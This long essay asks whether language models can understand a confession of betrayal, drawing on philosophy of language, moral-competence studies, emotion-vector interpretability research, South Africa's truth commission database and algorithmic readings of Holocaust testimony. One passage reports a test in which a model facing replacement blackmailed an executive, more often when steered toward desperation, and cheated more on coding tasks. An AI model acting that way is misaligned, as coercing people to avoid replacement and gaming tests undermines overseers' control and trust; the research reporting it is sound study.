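Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, were not convinced by the octopus argument. They agreed that an octopus with access only to two people's conversations could not go beyond them, but asked what would happen if it had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable for twenty years. It would have read a lot about bears and might well give sensible advice about them, although it still couldn't recognise one.

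The fallacy in Sahlgren and Carlsson's title is the assumption that understanding is a single thing. If someone carrying a heavy load calls out "door!", one listener can use the word correctly in a sentence, another can point to the door, and a third realises that the person needs help and opens it. Sahlgren and Carlsson call these structural, referential and social understanding, and they add performative understanding for the ability to carry out an instruction. In these terms, the friend across the table may never have met the brother, and so may have less referential understanding of the confession than one would expect. The friend's social understanding, which includes recognising that the speaker is confessing, matters much more.

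They also argued that the opposing definition has an absurd consequence. If understanding means recognising intents, a scripted program that books restaurant tables and sorts callers' answers into a few fixed intents understands language better than a model that reads almost as well as people do. Bender and Koller could reply that the booking program recognises nothing, because its programmers did the sorting in advance. But they would need to explain what recognising an intent involves beyond responding to it correctly.

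The bear example is now weak, because chatbots readily produce advice about bears. Many models also train on images, and Moore (2022) notes in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* that Bender and Koller allowed for meaning in models that tie words to pictures. The worry about intent has lasted better. Sahlgren and Carlsson themselves grant that a language model has no will of its own and produces output only when a person prompts it.

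Pock and colleagues make a much bolder claim than Sahlgren and Carlsson. They define a concept by its relations, so the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness means and everything that means fairness. Language models learn such relations from a whole society's writing. Pock and colleagues therefore conclude that a model already grasps morality "in concept" before developers train it to behave well. By this standard, a model grasps betrayal because it has learned the links between betrayal and trust, secrets, informers and Judas.

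Much of that conclusion follows from the definition. Anyone who thinks that grasping betrayal takes more than knowing how it relates to other ideas will reject the definition, and the argument gives them little reason to reconsider. The theory is also awkward for the speaker. Pock and colleagues describe a society's stock of meanings as permanently in conflict with itself, so a model that has absorbed all of it has absorbed what informers tell themselves as well as what their victims say about them.

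### Whether the reply means anything

Keshet denied that a model commits itself to anything by writing "I won't tell anyone". According to many theories in the philosophy of language, the words don't mean anything when a chatbot produces them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, sorts the arguments into three groups. Externalists hold that a word refers to something only through the right causal or social connections, which a chatbot's words lack. Intentionalists hold that a speaker's intentions or commitments give an utterance its meaning, and a chatbot has none. Conventionalists hold that following a convention, such as driving on the left, requires being able to do otherwise. They think a chatbot no more follows a convention than a heart does when it pumps blood.

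Mallory accepts that the output of current chatbots is literally meaningless, but he denies that their users must be deluded. He thinks they are playing a game of make-believe that teaches them about the real world. Someone who is told that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot can learn where Crotone is without believing that Italy is a boot. In the same way, a user can learn the capital of Burkina Faso by pretending that a character called Siri has told them.

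This account works better for facts than for promises. Imagining a discreet character doesn't tell a user who can read the company's logs. But Mallory helps the defender of machine understanding by separating what a network represents from what its text means. He argues that a parrot's brain may represent things even if its speech has no content. A program might then take in the whole confession and still be unable to say anything meaningful in return.

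Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a moral reason for denying that a language model can assert anything in the way people do. People who talk cooperatively have what he calls discursive respect for each other, meaning that they are disposed to consider what the other person wants from the conversation and to speak accordingly. He argues that anyone who receives this respect owes it in return, because otherwise they are "mooching". Since we owe language models no such respect, he concludes that they can't have it for us, and so can't meet a condition for assertion.

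The argument is valid, but a user who is sure that a chatbot attends to what they want could reason in the opposite direction and conclude that they do owe it something. Almotahari says he means only to raise a doubt about whether models know what words mean. He succeeds, and he also identifies something a person confessing would want, which is a listener who cares about getting it right for them.

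The most sweeping denial is Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (July 2026), which starts from Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, a shared activity in which words get their meaning from how people use them and correct each other. Fenoglio argues that people and language models play a new kind of game in which only the people maintain the rules. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for it, and it counts as a reason or a promise only if they treat it as one. A better model wouldn't change this, because a speaker can make a commitment only from a position in which others can challenge them, impose sanctions and stop taking their word. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine that position.

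If he is right, no test of a model's abilities could show that it is answerable for what it has heard. New products therefore can't refute the theory, but it also explains little about what a model grasps. Fenoglio adopts the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that the receiver completes an act of communication. When a person confesses to a chatbot, the chatbot is the receiver. If it can't complete anything, the confession would seem, strangely, to stay unfinished until a human reads it, perhaps a company employee or a relative with the speaker's phone.

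### Understanding why it was wrong

In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills distinguished understanding why something is wrong from knowing *that* it is wrong, which a person can learn by taking someone else's word for it. Understanding why, for Hills, involves a set of abilities. Suppose that telling the pursuers was wrong because the brother had trusted the speaker and the pursuers meant to harm him. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation and give it in their own words. They can conclude from the trust and the danger that the telling was wrong, and if they hear only that it was wrong, they can supply the reasons.

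They can also extend the explanation to similar cases. If the speaker had revealed where a stranger was, there would be no broken trust, but the danger would remain. If the brother had taken an overdose and the people looking for him were paramedics, telling them might have been right.

An examiner can test all these abilities by asking questions, but some are better evidence of understanding than others. A model's training text contains many explanations of why betrayal is wrong, so a model could follow or repeat one without much understanding. Correct answers about new cases are harder to fake. Hills also requires the person to *judge* that the act was wrong for those reasons, which brings back the dispute about whether a program has beliefs. Her abilities do not include feeling anything, so someone could have all of them and still not be moved by the confession.

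Moore warns that correct answers can come from the wrong kind of process. Someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking hasn't understood the question, and an enormous table listing a sensible reply to every possible input wouldn't understand it either. Good behaviour, he concludes, is necessary for understanding but may not be enough, so researchers may have to look inside the machine. He thinks people can judge each other without looking inside because they assume other minds work much like their own, which they can't assume of a chatbot.

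In a February 2026 roadmap in Nature, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without real understanding. They separate moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them *because of* the morally relevant considerations. They recommend both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that competence in a stronger sense also includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. No set of test answers could show that a model is concerned for the brother, and the paper concludes that current models lack competence in this stronger sense.

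Most tests so far have not looked for competence in either sense. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked models for a verdict, such as whether an act was wrong, and 33 asked for a justification. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, the ability behind a question like "What happened to him?" In almost all the papers, the researchers had picked out the morally relevant facts for the model. By the survey's count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered.

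The same three researchers and two colleagues had tried to fill that gap. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first experiment, the models and a group of lay people read 12 short moral stories from published datasets, then identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named any missing information. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task, and four did significantly better at identifying the relevant features.

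For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also recruited professional philosophers to respond, and 586 new judges compared the answers. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than lay people at identifying what mattered, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well.

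The researchers report these results as log-odds, where zero means level with the lay answers. A score of β means a judge prefers the model's answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). Claude's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so its chance of beating a lay answer fell from about 53 per cent to about 41. In the second experiment, Gemini's chance was about 45 per cent and DeepSeek's about 47. These differences are real, but a judge would still often have preferred the model's answer.

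Several features of the design make the drop harder to interpret. For each story, the researchers chose the best of several lay answers, so they compared the models with answers better than an average person's. The two experiments used different stories and different judges, so the hidden facts may not explain the whole change. GPT-4o rewrote the stories for the second experiment and was also tested on them. The philosophers did no better than lay people on any task, so either moral expertise doesn't help with such stories or the judges couldn't recognize it. Developers have since replaced all six models, and the newer ones may do better.

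Still, the second experiment is closer to how people confess. Someone may type the example sentence between a complaint about a bad knee and a question about train times, without using any word like "betrayed". A listener who relies on such words will miss many betrayals.

Other tests suggest that models' moral judgements are less consistent than people's. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from the lab behind the experiment, compares the general moral values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their judgements of particular cases. It reports that the values explained between 1 and 10 per cent of the variation in the judgements, against 17 to 38 per cent for people. Those models are older still, and the human figures are also low. But Hills's abilities all depend on carrying a reason from one case to another, which a model fails to do if it endorses loyalty in general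 and ignores it in particular cases.

### Guilt inside the model

Moore's advice to look inside has become easier to follow. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal vectors as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. For guilt, this left a direction in the space of possible vectors, which they call an emotion vector.

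They then checked whether these vectors tracked emotions in other texts. The vector for "guilty" raised the probability of words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed", and the one for "sad" did the same for "grief" and "tears". The researchers also wrote messages that implied an emotion without naming it. In one, a user had gone to a party and forgotten their mother's birthday. The vectors generally matched the implied emotions.

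A test with painkillers bears more directly on whether a model can register how grave something is. A user cheerfully writes that they have taken some Tylenol, that the pain has gone, and that they would like more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the vector for "terrified" became more active in the later layers. The user still sounded delighted, so the model had registered the danger and not just the tone. Recognizing the gravity of a quiet sentence about a brother's hiding place takes the same ability, and a functionalist could fairly cite this result as a small piece of evidence that models have it.

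The model also used one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and a different, almost unrelated set for the emotion of the other party. Neither set was specific to the user or the chatbot, and both worked equally well for two invented characters.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affected what the model did by adding them to its calculations or subtracting them, a technique known as steering. In one test scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. In some coding tasks, steering towards desperation made the model cheat more often, with no sign of emotion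 in its text.

Steering also changed how the model responded to people in distress. A user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters and they were now afraid to paint. Normally the model politely questioned this and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. With more of the "loving" vector, it gave a worse response, encouraging the user to treat the paintings as a gift. These experiments concern desperation, calm and affection. A similar experiment on guilt would be needed to show how that vector affects the response to a confession.

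Sofroniew and colleagues say that none of this implies that the model feels anything. They call what they found functional emotions, meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion. A novelist can represent a character's guilt precisely enough to decide what the character does next without feeling guilty. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that steering doesn't rule out the possibility that a model also represents guilt without feeling it. A model uses its representation of guilt to predict text, so changing the representation will change the text whether or not any guilt is present.

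Asking the model about its own state doesn't help much. Fenoglio describes experiments in which Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's calculations and measured how this changed what the model reported about itself. Lindsey found limited introspective awareness that was highly unreliable and depended on context. A chatbot's statement "I feel terrible about your brother" may have some connection with its internal state, but it isn't a reliable report of that state.

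*Functional Emotion Without Character* proposes better evidence that a model has emotions of its own. Such an emotion would have to depend on the model's history in a way that the emotions in its training text couldn't fully explain. For guilt, this might mean a state that arises when the model itself has passed on a secret, and that differs from its representation of a character who has done so. The vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found apply to any speaker, which is some evidence against such a state. It isn't decisive, because people may also draw on their own capacity for guilt when they imagine someone else's.

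Another difficulty is how long emotions last. A friend who let the speaker's secret slip might feel guilty for weeks, even while talking about other things. The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the passage the model is processing. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that stayed active throughout a conversation and found no convincing one, although the model can recover an emotion from earlier text.

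## The database of South Africa's truth commission

In the late 1990s South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC) took more than 21,000 statements about political violence, and its staff turned them into rows in a database. People listened to the statements, read them and coded them, which means they sorted the content into fixed categories so that others could count and search it. Computers only stored and sorted the rows, so a machine's failure to understand can't explain anything that was lost in the process.

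Parliament set up the commission after the end of apartheid, the system of white rule and racial segregation, and Archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired it. It investigated politically motivated killings, torture, severe ill-treatment and abductions committed between March 1960 and May 1994. The law also required it to restore victims' dignity by letting them tell their stories. Gerald O'Sullivan, who managed its information systems, reports in *The South African Truth and Reconciliation Commission* that it collected 21,298 statements describing 37,672 gross violations of human rights, and that perpetrators submitted 7,127 applications for amnesty.

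### One statement's route

On 28 February 1989 attackers shot thirteen-year-old Finkie Msomi in the Soweto house of her aunt, Dudu Chili, and burned the house down. Chili blamed the Mandela United Football Club, a group around Winnie Madikizela-Mandela that had been hunting Chili's son Sibusiso because he refused to join. The police had arrested Chili that day, and when an officer drove her home the next day, she saw a poster announcing the death of a thirteen-year-old girl but didn't realize the girl was Finkie.

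Chili told all this to the commission. Themba Kubheka, who worked in the commission's data processing unit, reproduces Chili's statement and part of its coding in a chapter that accompanies O'Sullivan's and has the same main title.

Lars Buur, a Danish anthropologist who did fieldwork inside the commission, describes in *Monumental History* (1999) how such a statement usually began. The victim talked for twenty or thirty minutes in their preferred language. The statement taker asked about times, places and names, wrote the story down in English, and seldom read it back. The two then spent about an hour and a half sorting the story into the categories on the form.

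Staff registered each statement under a reference number and passed it to a data processor. The processor read it through, marked every name, and listed each person as a victim, perpetrator or witness. The processor then wrote a summary and filled in a coding sheet, and the results went into the database. Investigators looked for supporting evidence such as death certificates and hospital files, and commissioners decided whether each violation was a gross violation under the law. The last stages started late because the public hearings took up attention, and for a long time the data processors received no feedback on the quality of their work.

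Patrick Ball, who advised the commission on its methods, had brought a model known as "who did what to whom" from other truth commissions. Kubheka explains it with the sentence "John hit Jane on the head", in which an act links a perpetrator to a victim. A longer account becomes a series of such acts, each with its own date, place, victim, perpetrators and witnesses. The same person can be recorded as the victim of one act and the perpetrator of another.

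Coders split Chili's statement into thirteen acts, and Kubheka prints three of them: Chili's own detention, the burning of Finkie, and Sibusiso's detention in a police cell, where he spent almost a year in isolation. The entry for Finkie's burning gives the outcome as "Injury", although Chili had said the girl died on the spot from a gunshot before the fire. When several injuries might have caused a death, coders were told to enter each as severe ill-treatment and add a separate killing of unknown cause. Neither the summary nor any of the printed acts mentions the poster. One detail of grief remains in the list of witnesses, where a coder wrote that Finkie's father "watched helplessly" as the house burned.

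For each act, the data processor chose a category and then a type, such as killing by shooting. The categories were the four kinds of gross violation and "associated violations", such as detention, which helped to explain the others. The staff had spent almost three months in daily meetings listing every violent act that one person could commit against another, and had arrived at about 200 types. In September 1996 the management told them to cut the list to about 50, and after much argument they settled on 90. Data processors objected that whipping someone, hitting them with a gun and beating the soles of their feet would now all be recorded as "beating". Kubheka concedes that the shorter list made the work easier and let them process more statements.

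### "I told them where my brother was hiding"

According to the coding, the police detained Sibusiso to punish him for the death of a club member and to find out where his brothers were. Nothing in the printed record suggests that he told them. But some people held in such cells did give the police information, and one of them could have said the example sentence to a statement taker.

On its own, the sentence would produce no act at all, because it doesn't say what happened to the brother, and Kubheka's guide repeatedly tells coders not to assume anything. The scheme also has no code for informing on someone. The nearest is "framing", which covers a person whom others *label* an informer. (In the early list of violent acts, "betray" appears among the synonyms for verbal abuse.) Suppose, then, that the speaker says more:

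| What the speaker says | Where a coder would probably put it |
|---|---|
| The police beat me for two days. | An act: torture by beating, with the speaker as victim |
| They wanted to know where my brother was. | The reason for that act |
| I told them where my brother was hiding. | The outcome of that act |
| They went there and shot him. | A second act: killing by shooting, with the brother as victim |
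| I still can't sleep. | The answers about consequences, as emotional suffering |
| He had trusted me. | No field; at most a few words of free text |

Kubheka's examples support the second and third rows. His guide gives one example of a reason, that torturers wanted a statement implicating somebody else, and one of an outcome, that a victim signed a confession after two hours of torture. The confession of betrayal thus becomes a result of what the police did to the speaker. That may be a fair judgement about blame, but the speaker might not share it. Both acts would carry the same reference number, but none of the main tables O'Sullivan describes has a link showing that one act led to another, so a reader would depend on the free text for that.

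If the speaker sold the address instead, the killing is the only act left to code. The guide defines perpetrators as those who carried out an act, ordered it or helped to conceive it, so a coder would have to decide whether selling an address counts as helping to conceive a killing. If the coder decided it didn't, the database could list the man who sold his brother's address as a witness to his brother's death, because the guide's rule is to enter people who don't seem to fit any category, such as lawyers and district surgeons, as witnesses.

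The form that O'Sullivan reprints has a good deal of room for grief, with questions about emotional suffering, broken marriages, children who had to leave school, and whether the person making the statement would like to meet the perpetrators. It has no question about whether that person was guilty or felt guilty. A speaker could write about guilt on the additional pages, but O'Sullivan lists no database field for it. Such a speaker might have applied for amnesty, but the form gives political reasons and full details as the conditions for amnesty and doesn't mention remorse. Kubheka says one problem his unit had to solve was that some people sought both amnesty and recognition as victims in the same document.

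The form did require people to vouch for their words, which Moran thinks is essential to telling. Everyone who made a statement had to declare that it was true to the best of their knowledge and "binding on my conscience", and the database recorded who had done so.

### The case for coding

A person who listened to statements for eight hours a day, at half an hour each, would need more than 1,300 working days to hear them all, and would have forgotten most of the early ones long before the end. Coding lets an institution compare more statements than one person could remember. In McMaster University's *References to Narrative and Story in TRC Reports of African Countries* (2023), Liberia's truth commission explains that definitions had to be clear enough for every coder to classify the same story in the same way, because otherwise it could not count violations by county or year and study their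 pattern.

One of the first graphs from the database compared fatal with non-fatal violations over the whole period. Another showed that most of the people who came to the statement takers were middle-aged women, as the statement takers had thought. The database also connected stories whose tellers might never have met. Chili's summary refers to nineteen other statements and applications, so commissioners didn't have to rely on her word alone.

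A form can also bring out things that a free story omits. O'Sullivan found that people naturally concentrated on the worst of what had happened and said less about the perpetrators, the place and the politics of the time. A partly structured form improved the record on all three. It also included a reminder for women who came to speak about relatives to say what had happened to themselves.

O'Sullivan also tested a more rigid form, modelled on a vehicle licence application. He compared how many words reached the database and concluded that the commission had lost almost all the context and gained nothing, so the commission dropped the form. This is good evidence that the designers cared about context, but a word count can't show whether the surviving words were the ones that mattered to the speaker.

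Coding also had a practical purpose, because victims needed an accurate record as well as a sympathetic listener. In its final report, the TRC explained that staff of the President's Fund were still using the database to record payments. It recommended matching the victims named in amnesty applications against those in the statements, so that nobody in need of reparation would be missed.

### What the critics thought was lost

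Richard Wilson, an anthropologist who studied the commission over five years, argued in *The Politics of Truth and Reconciliation in South Africa* (2001) that its coding removed narrative and meaning from what people said. Kubheka's history of the form partly supports this, since the form began as a narrative and became a questionnaire.

Buur reports that the form grew from eight pages to more than twenty, while the space for the victim's story shrank from six pages to one and a half. One version had no space for the story. Staff told him that writing six pages by hand took too long, that the stories didn't follow the order of events closely enough for the database, and that statement takers found it hard to keep their distance from what they heard. Some statement takers were relieved when the space shrank.

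He also went with two investigators to a family near Cape Town whose son had submitted a four-line statement. About twenty years earlier, police had shot the son in the stomach while he was on his way to the butcher. His father wanted to know what the family should do now that pain kept their eldest son from working in winter. The investigators wanted the date, the hospital, and the names of the policeman, the doctor and the lawyer. Relatives and friends searched the drawers and consulted an Islamic calendar, but they could date the shooting only to the year when a certain neighbour still lived behind the house. One investigator had already worked out that it was 1976. When he told the family, they added the year to their story, and at the end the son showed his scar.

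A year later the investigator told Buur that, as far as he remembered, he had classified the case as outside the commission's mandate. The son had not been politically active and had merely been in the wrong place. The final decision lay with the commissioners.

Buur argues that processing statements in this way produces one particular kind of history. A calendar date separates the shooting from the neighbour and the house, which lets people who have never met the family connect it with other events of 1976. If the commission accepted the case, the family could then see itself as part of a national story. Buur does not think the method was fundamentally wrong, and the victims he interviewed had generally found giving a statement a good experience.

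Other critics object to counting individual acts. *The Bitter Aloe Project*, a later paper on the commission's records, reports their complaint that this focus hides how a repressive system worked. Parts of the coding scheme support the complaint. Apartheid governments removed whole communities from their land, but the final list includes "forced removal" as one of several examples of destruction of property, which is only an associated violation.

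O'Sullivan and Kubheka both concede part of the criticism, though neither answers Wilson or Buur by name. O'Sullivan writes that before corroboration began, the data often represented a processor's understanding of a hasty statement, translated during an interview with someone who may have been traumatised. Staff also corrected records by overwriting them. With more time, he would have kept each person's original version separate from the corroborated one and from the official finding, so that researchers could compare them. Kubheka remarks that investigators' understanding of a conflict will not always fit easily into a form. Both defend coding as necessary for the commission's work, without claiming that the codes contained everything the speakers had meant.

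### Machine learning on the coded records

Since 2019 a team at the University of Kentucky has applied machine learning to part of the database. According to *The Bitter Aloe Project*, a 2016 court judgment ordered the release of 21,399 victims' names, with their ages and a short description of what had happened to each. The descriptions total about 780,000 words, or roughly 36 per victim. The authorities withheld the perpetrators' names, and the team doesn't know what became of the statement takers' handwritten notes.

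The team first trained models to pick out the names of places and organisations, a technique called named entity recognition. It used the results to build a map and a network that links victims to 783 organisations. The map shows rural districts, such as Ikwezi in the Eastern Cape, that had unusually high levels of violence for their population but received less attention in the hearings. The network helped the team discover that two separate vigilante groups, hundreds of kilometres apart, had both been called the "A-Team".

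Both the map and the network can be misread. Team members placed about 800 locations by hand, including some as vague as "in a forest", and the pattern on the map depends on who came forward as well as on where violence happened. A link in the network means only that a description mentions an organisation, which may not have been responsible.

The team also used sentence embeddings, which represent each text as one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A researcher can choose one victim and have the software rank the others by how similar their descriptions are. The team tried this with Ernest Malgas, a member of the African National Congress (ANC) whom the government imprisoned on Robben Island from 1963 to 1977 and whom police later tortured. The closest match, with a similarity of 0.80, was another ANC member who had been detained, tortured and sentenced to Robben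 Island. A keyword search for "torture" would have returned 1,415 descriptions. The fourth match was Helia Phungula, whose description concerns detention and torture in Durban but doesn't mention Robben Island. The team warns that users can read meaning into a chance cluster.

The method compares descriptions and has no access to the events behind them. In 1981 South African soldiers abducted Selby Mavuso, a member of the ANC's armed wing, from Mozambique. The description of his case says that police tried to recruit him, then shot him and burned his body. It leaves out that they tortured him and put poison in his beer, although the coding scheme has an entry for poison. The team can't tell whether the statement taker recorded these facts. Even a better model wouldn't recover them from the description.

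The team hopes that future truth commissions will be able to collect whole testimonies without first dividing them into acts, and still find patterns across them. Its members have begun to work with the public hearing transcripts, which may contain errors but preserve far more of what a witness said than a 36-word description does. Their *Dataset Card for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission Testimonies Dataset*, by Davis, Mattingly and colleagues, describes how they separated the transcripts by speaker, embedded each passage and grouped similar ones. Researchers have also used embeddings on the testimony of Holocaust survivors. The team has debated whether reading testimony at such a distance will encourage shortcuts, or give people on social media something to misuse.

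### What the coders knew

Unlike the man in Searle's room, who follows rules for symbols he doesn't understand, the commission's data processors understood the statements they coded, but their rules required them to keep some of that understanding out of the record. They had to code a statement exactly as it stood, even if they thought it untrue. If they recognised an event as part of the Soweto uprising of 1976 but the speaker hadn't said so, they could mention it in a note but not enter it as the political context. These rules deprived speakers of a coder's insight but also protected them from a coder's prejudices.

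The statement takers plainly grasped how grave the stories were, because they needed distance from them. The commission also accepted some responsibility for having heard them. It sent each person a letter under Tutu's name, thanking them for trusting it with their memories and promising a decision. Chili's letter is dated September 1998 but promises a decision by March 1998, so somebody made a mistake, and she could have complained to the commission about it.

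A thin record is therefore poor evidence that whoever made it failed to understand. A program that reduced the example sentence to "torture, beating; outcome, gave information" would be doing what the commission asked of people who understood the sentence very well. But a program could also learn to assign the same codes correctly without understanding much.

The data processors showed their understanding more clearly when they objected to the shorter list of codes. They knew that a person beaten on the soles of the feet had suffered something the word "beating" didn't convey, and said so before management overruled them. To find out whether a program had understood a statement in that way, someone would have to ask it what its own coding had left out.

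## Holocaust testimony read by algorithms

South Africa's statement takers mostly heard from people who knew what had happened to them and wanted someone to write it down. The psychoanalyst Dori Laub thought that survivors of massive trauma may not yet know their own story in that way, and come to know it by telling it to someone. Laub survived deportation to Transnistria as a small child. In 1979 he helped found the project that became Yale University's video archive of Holocaust testimonies, and according to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, he took part in 127 recording sessions.

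### The listener's part

Laub argues in "Bearing Witness, or the Vicissitudes of Listening" that massive trauma temporarily disables the mind's mechanisms for observing and recording. The survivor therefore has no finished record of the event to give, even when it is well documented elsewhere. The survivor comes to know the event only in telling it, and because telling requires a listener, the listener helps create that knowledge. Laub compares the listener to a "blank screen" on which the event leaves its first mark. On his account, a program that reads the transcript years later cannot do the listener's main job, because the interviewer has already done it.

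Much of the argument depends on the claim about memory, which is open to dispute. In *Witnessing Witnessing*, Thomas Trezise (2014) questions the idea that traumatic experience is inherently unspeakable, and asks whether such theories silence survivors. But he values Laub's more modest point that a good listener lets survivors hear themselves and speak about what they went through as something in the past.

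Giving testimony may not require anybody else in the room. In *Speaking for the Past*, published in Real Life, the computer scientist Ben Lee writes about his grandmother, the only one of her family to survive Auschwitz. Every few nights in the autumn of 1977, she went up to her attic, switched on a tape recorder and talked about her life. Nobody was listening, but she told her stories to a picture of her daughter on the desk.

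Laub's best-known example is a woman in her late sixties who described the prisoners' uprising at Auschwitz to interviewers from the Yale archive. She spoke almost in a whisper until she came to the uprising, when she suddenly grew animated and said that four chimneys had gone up in flames. Months later, historians at a conference watched the video and objected that only one chimney had blown up. If she was wrong about that, they said, nobody could rely on the rest of her account, and Holocaust deniers would use the mistake. Laub replied that she was testifying to the uprising itself, which mattered more than the number of chimneys. Armed Jewish revolts were unheard of in Auschwitz, so one exploding chimney was as incredible as four.

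Trezise thinks the historians and Laub both overstate their case. Historians can deal with a wrong number in ordinary ways, such as comparing testimonies, and don't need to throw out everything else a witness says. One of them also complained that the uprising "historically, made no difference", which is a judgement, not a fact. But Laub added a good deal to the woman's account. She said that flames shot into the sky and people were running, and his retelling adds battle cries and jubilant sounds from behind the barbed wire. Trezise argues that she is probably a composite of at least three women on the archive's tapes, with some features exaggerated or invented.

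Laub's embellishment is a reason to distrust human listeners, but it does little to show that a machine can understand testimony. A program that checked the woman's words against the historical record would find the wrong number at once. To hear what Laub heard, it would also have to recognize how impossible a revolt had seemed to the prisoners. A current chatbot might well offer that interpretation, if only because its training text probably includes discussions of Laub's essay, in which case it would be repeating his interpretation.

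### From a trauma inventory to triplets

People counted things in survivors' testimony long before computers could help. The psychologist David Boder was the first to record displaced survivors' voices after the war. In the summer and early autumn of 1946 he took a wire recorder to camps and safe houses in France, Switzerland, Italy and Germany. He interviewed more than a hundred people in nine languages and asked them over 16,000 questions.

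Boder then spent nearly ten years preparing translations of 70 interviews, which he indexed by subject, place and person. He also drew up a "trauma inventory" of 46 types of trauma and violence. A reader could score a testimony by counting how many of these types occurred in it. Such scores make testimonies comparable, but a plain count gives starvation the same weight as the killing of a child.

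Boder interviewed Anna Kovitzka, who had given birth to a daughter in the Grodno ghetto. She and her husband escaped with the baby and left her with a Christian woman, but a neighbour denounced the woman and the child was killed. Boder's index terms for the interview include childbirth, burials, escapes and thirst, but a reader could barely tell from them that a mother is talking about losing her child.

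The Shoah Foundation at the University of Southern California holds the world's largest digital archive of Holocaust and genocide testimony. In an early essay, *The Ethics of the Algorithm*, Todd Presner, a professor of European languages at the University of California, Los Angeles, put its size at nearly 52,000 testimonies and more than 100,000 hours of video, which would take more than eleven years to play day and night. It has since grown to about 55,000 testimonies. To make the videos searchable, human indexers tagged one-minute segments with terms from a controlled vocabulary, much as the coders in South Africa did with acts of violence. Presner, much of whose work concerns the foundation, has looked for ways to index what such terms miss.

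His team has also used software to study the interviewers. The Foundation recruited people of many backgrounds, not only scholars and psychotherapists, and trained them to work consistently, but *Holocaust Memory in the Digital Age* notes that the interviews still vary considerably. The team collected 89,759 of the interviewers' questions and used a clustering algorithm to group those with similar meanings. According to USC Dornsife's *Todd Presner presents on new book about digital humanities and Holocaust memory*, a report of a 2024 lecture, researchers can use the clusters to see how questions differ between settings and change over time, and can then read each question in context. If the listener helps to make the testimony, as Laub thought, these questions are part of it, but so are silent cues such as an interviewer's expression, which may have encouraged a survivor to go on or to stop.

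From the survivors' own words, the team extracts *semantic triplets*, which record who did what to whom. The software first finds groups of words that belong together around a noun or a verb. It joins these into a subject, a relation and an object, and stores the other important words in the sentence as context. Rules then label each triplet as an action, an evaluation or orientation (background for the listener). Actions can be active, passive, coercive (something the speaker had to do) or speculative. People check the results afterward.

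| Sentence | Subject | Relation | Object | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We had to wear the yellow star. | We | had to wear | the yellow star | coercive |
| I removed the yellow patch. | I | removed | the yellow patch | active |
| They didn't shoot me. | They | didn't shoot | me | orientation |
| I told them where my brother was hiding. | I | told | them | probably active |

The third sentence comes from Erika Jacoby, who arrived in Auschwitz from Hungary as a teenager in 1944. As guards marched her group to the baths, she saw a swimming pool in the German officers' area. She jumped out of the line, dived in, swam across and came back. She tells this in about fifty seconds of a two-hour interview. The Foundation's index terms for that stretch of video cover camp intake procedures and family relations, and no keyword search would have led anyone to the pool. The triplets capture the episode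 because "I dove into the swimming pool" has a subject, a verb and an object.

This is strong evidence that a program can help people notice something that careful human indexers passed over. The meaning of the dive is less certain. The researchers call it an act of defiance and resistance. Jacoby said that she had needed to be alive, but she also called the dive irresponsible because her mother almost died of fright.

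A sentence from Kovitzka's interview shows how much the method can lose. She describes going down to a door with another woman, then standing across the street, hidden in a gateway, and says, "I saw how my child was lying on the snow." The software extracts four triplets. Three record these movements, and the fourth is "my child was lying on the snow". The software leaves out "I saw", the words that make Kovitzka an eyewitness. The full sentence stays in the database beside the triplets, so a researcher who checks it can restore the missing words.

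The method also has trouble with who is speaking. Kovitzka quotes her husband as saying that he couldn't make peace with "them" and that their child must be saved even if both parents died. The software turns this into two triplets and leaves out that the words were his. It also doesn't work out whom pronouns such as "he" or "they" refer to. The team tried a standard tool for this, but it succeeded only about half the time. In a first trial on four testimonies, which yielded more than 3,000 triplets, people corrected 6.5 per cent and threw out about 14 per cent.

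Together, these weaknesses would distort how the scheme classifies the confession in the last row of the table. It marks "I" and members of the speaker's family as victims and leaves "them" unidentified, so it would probably file the confession as a victim's free action, in the same column as Jacoby's dive. The team has since improved the extraction and applied it to more than a thousand testimonies, but more accurate grammatical analysis alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish a rescue from a betrayal.

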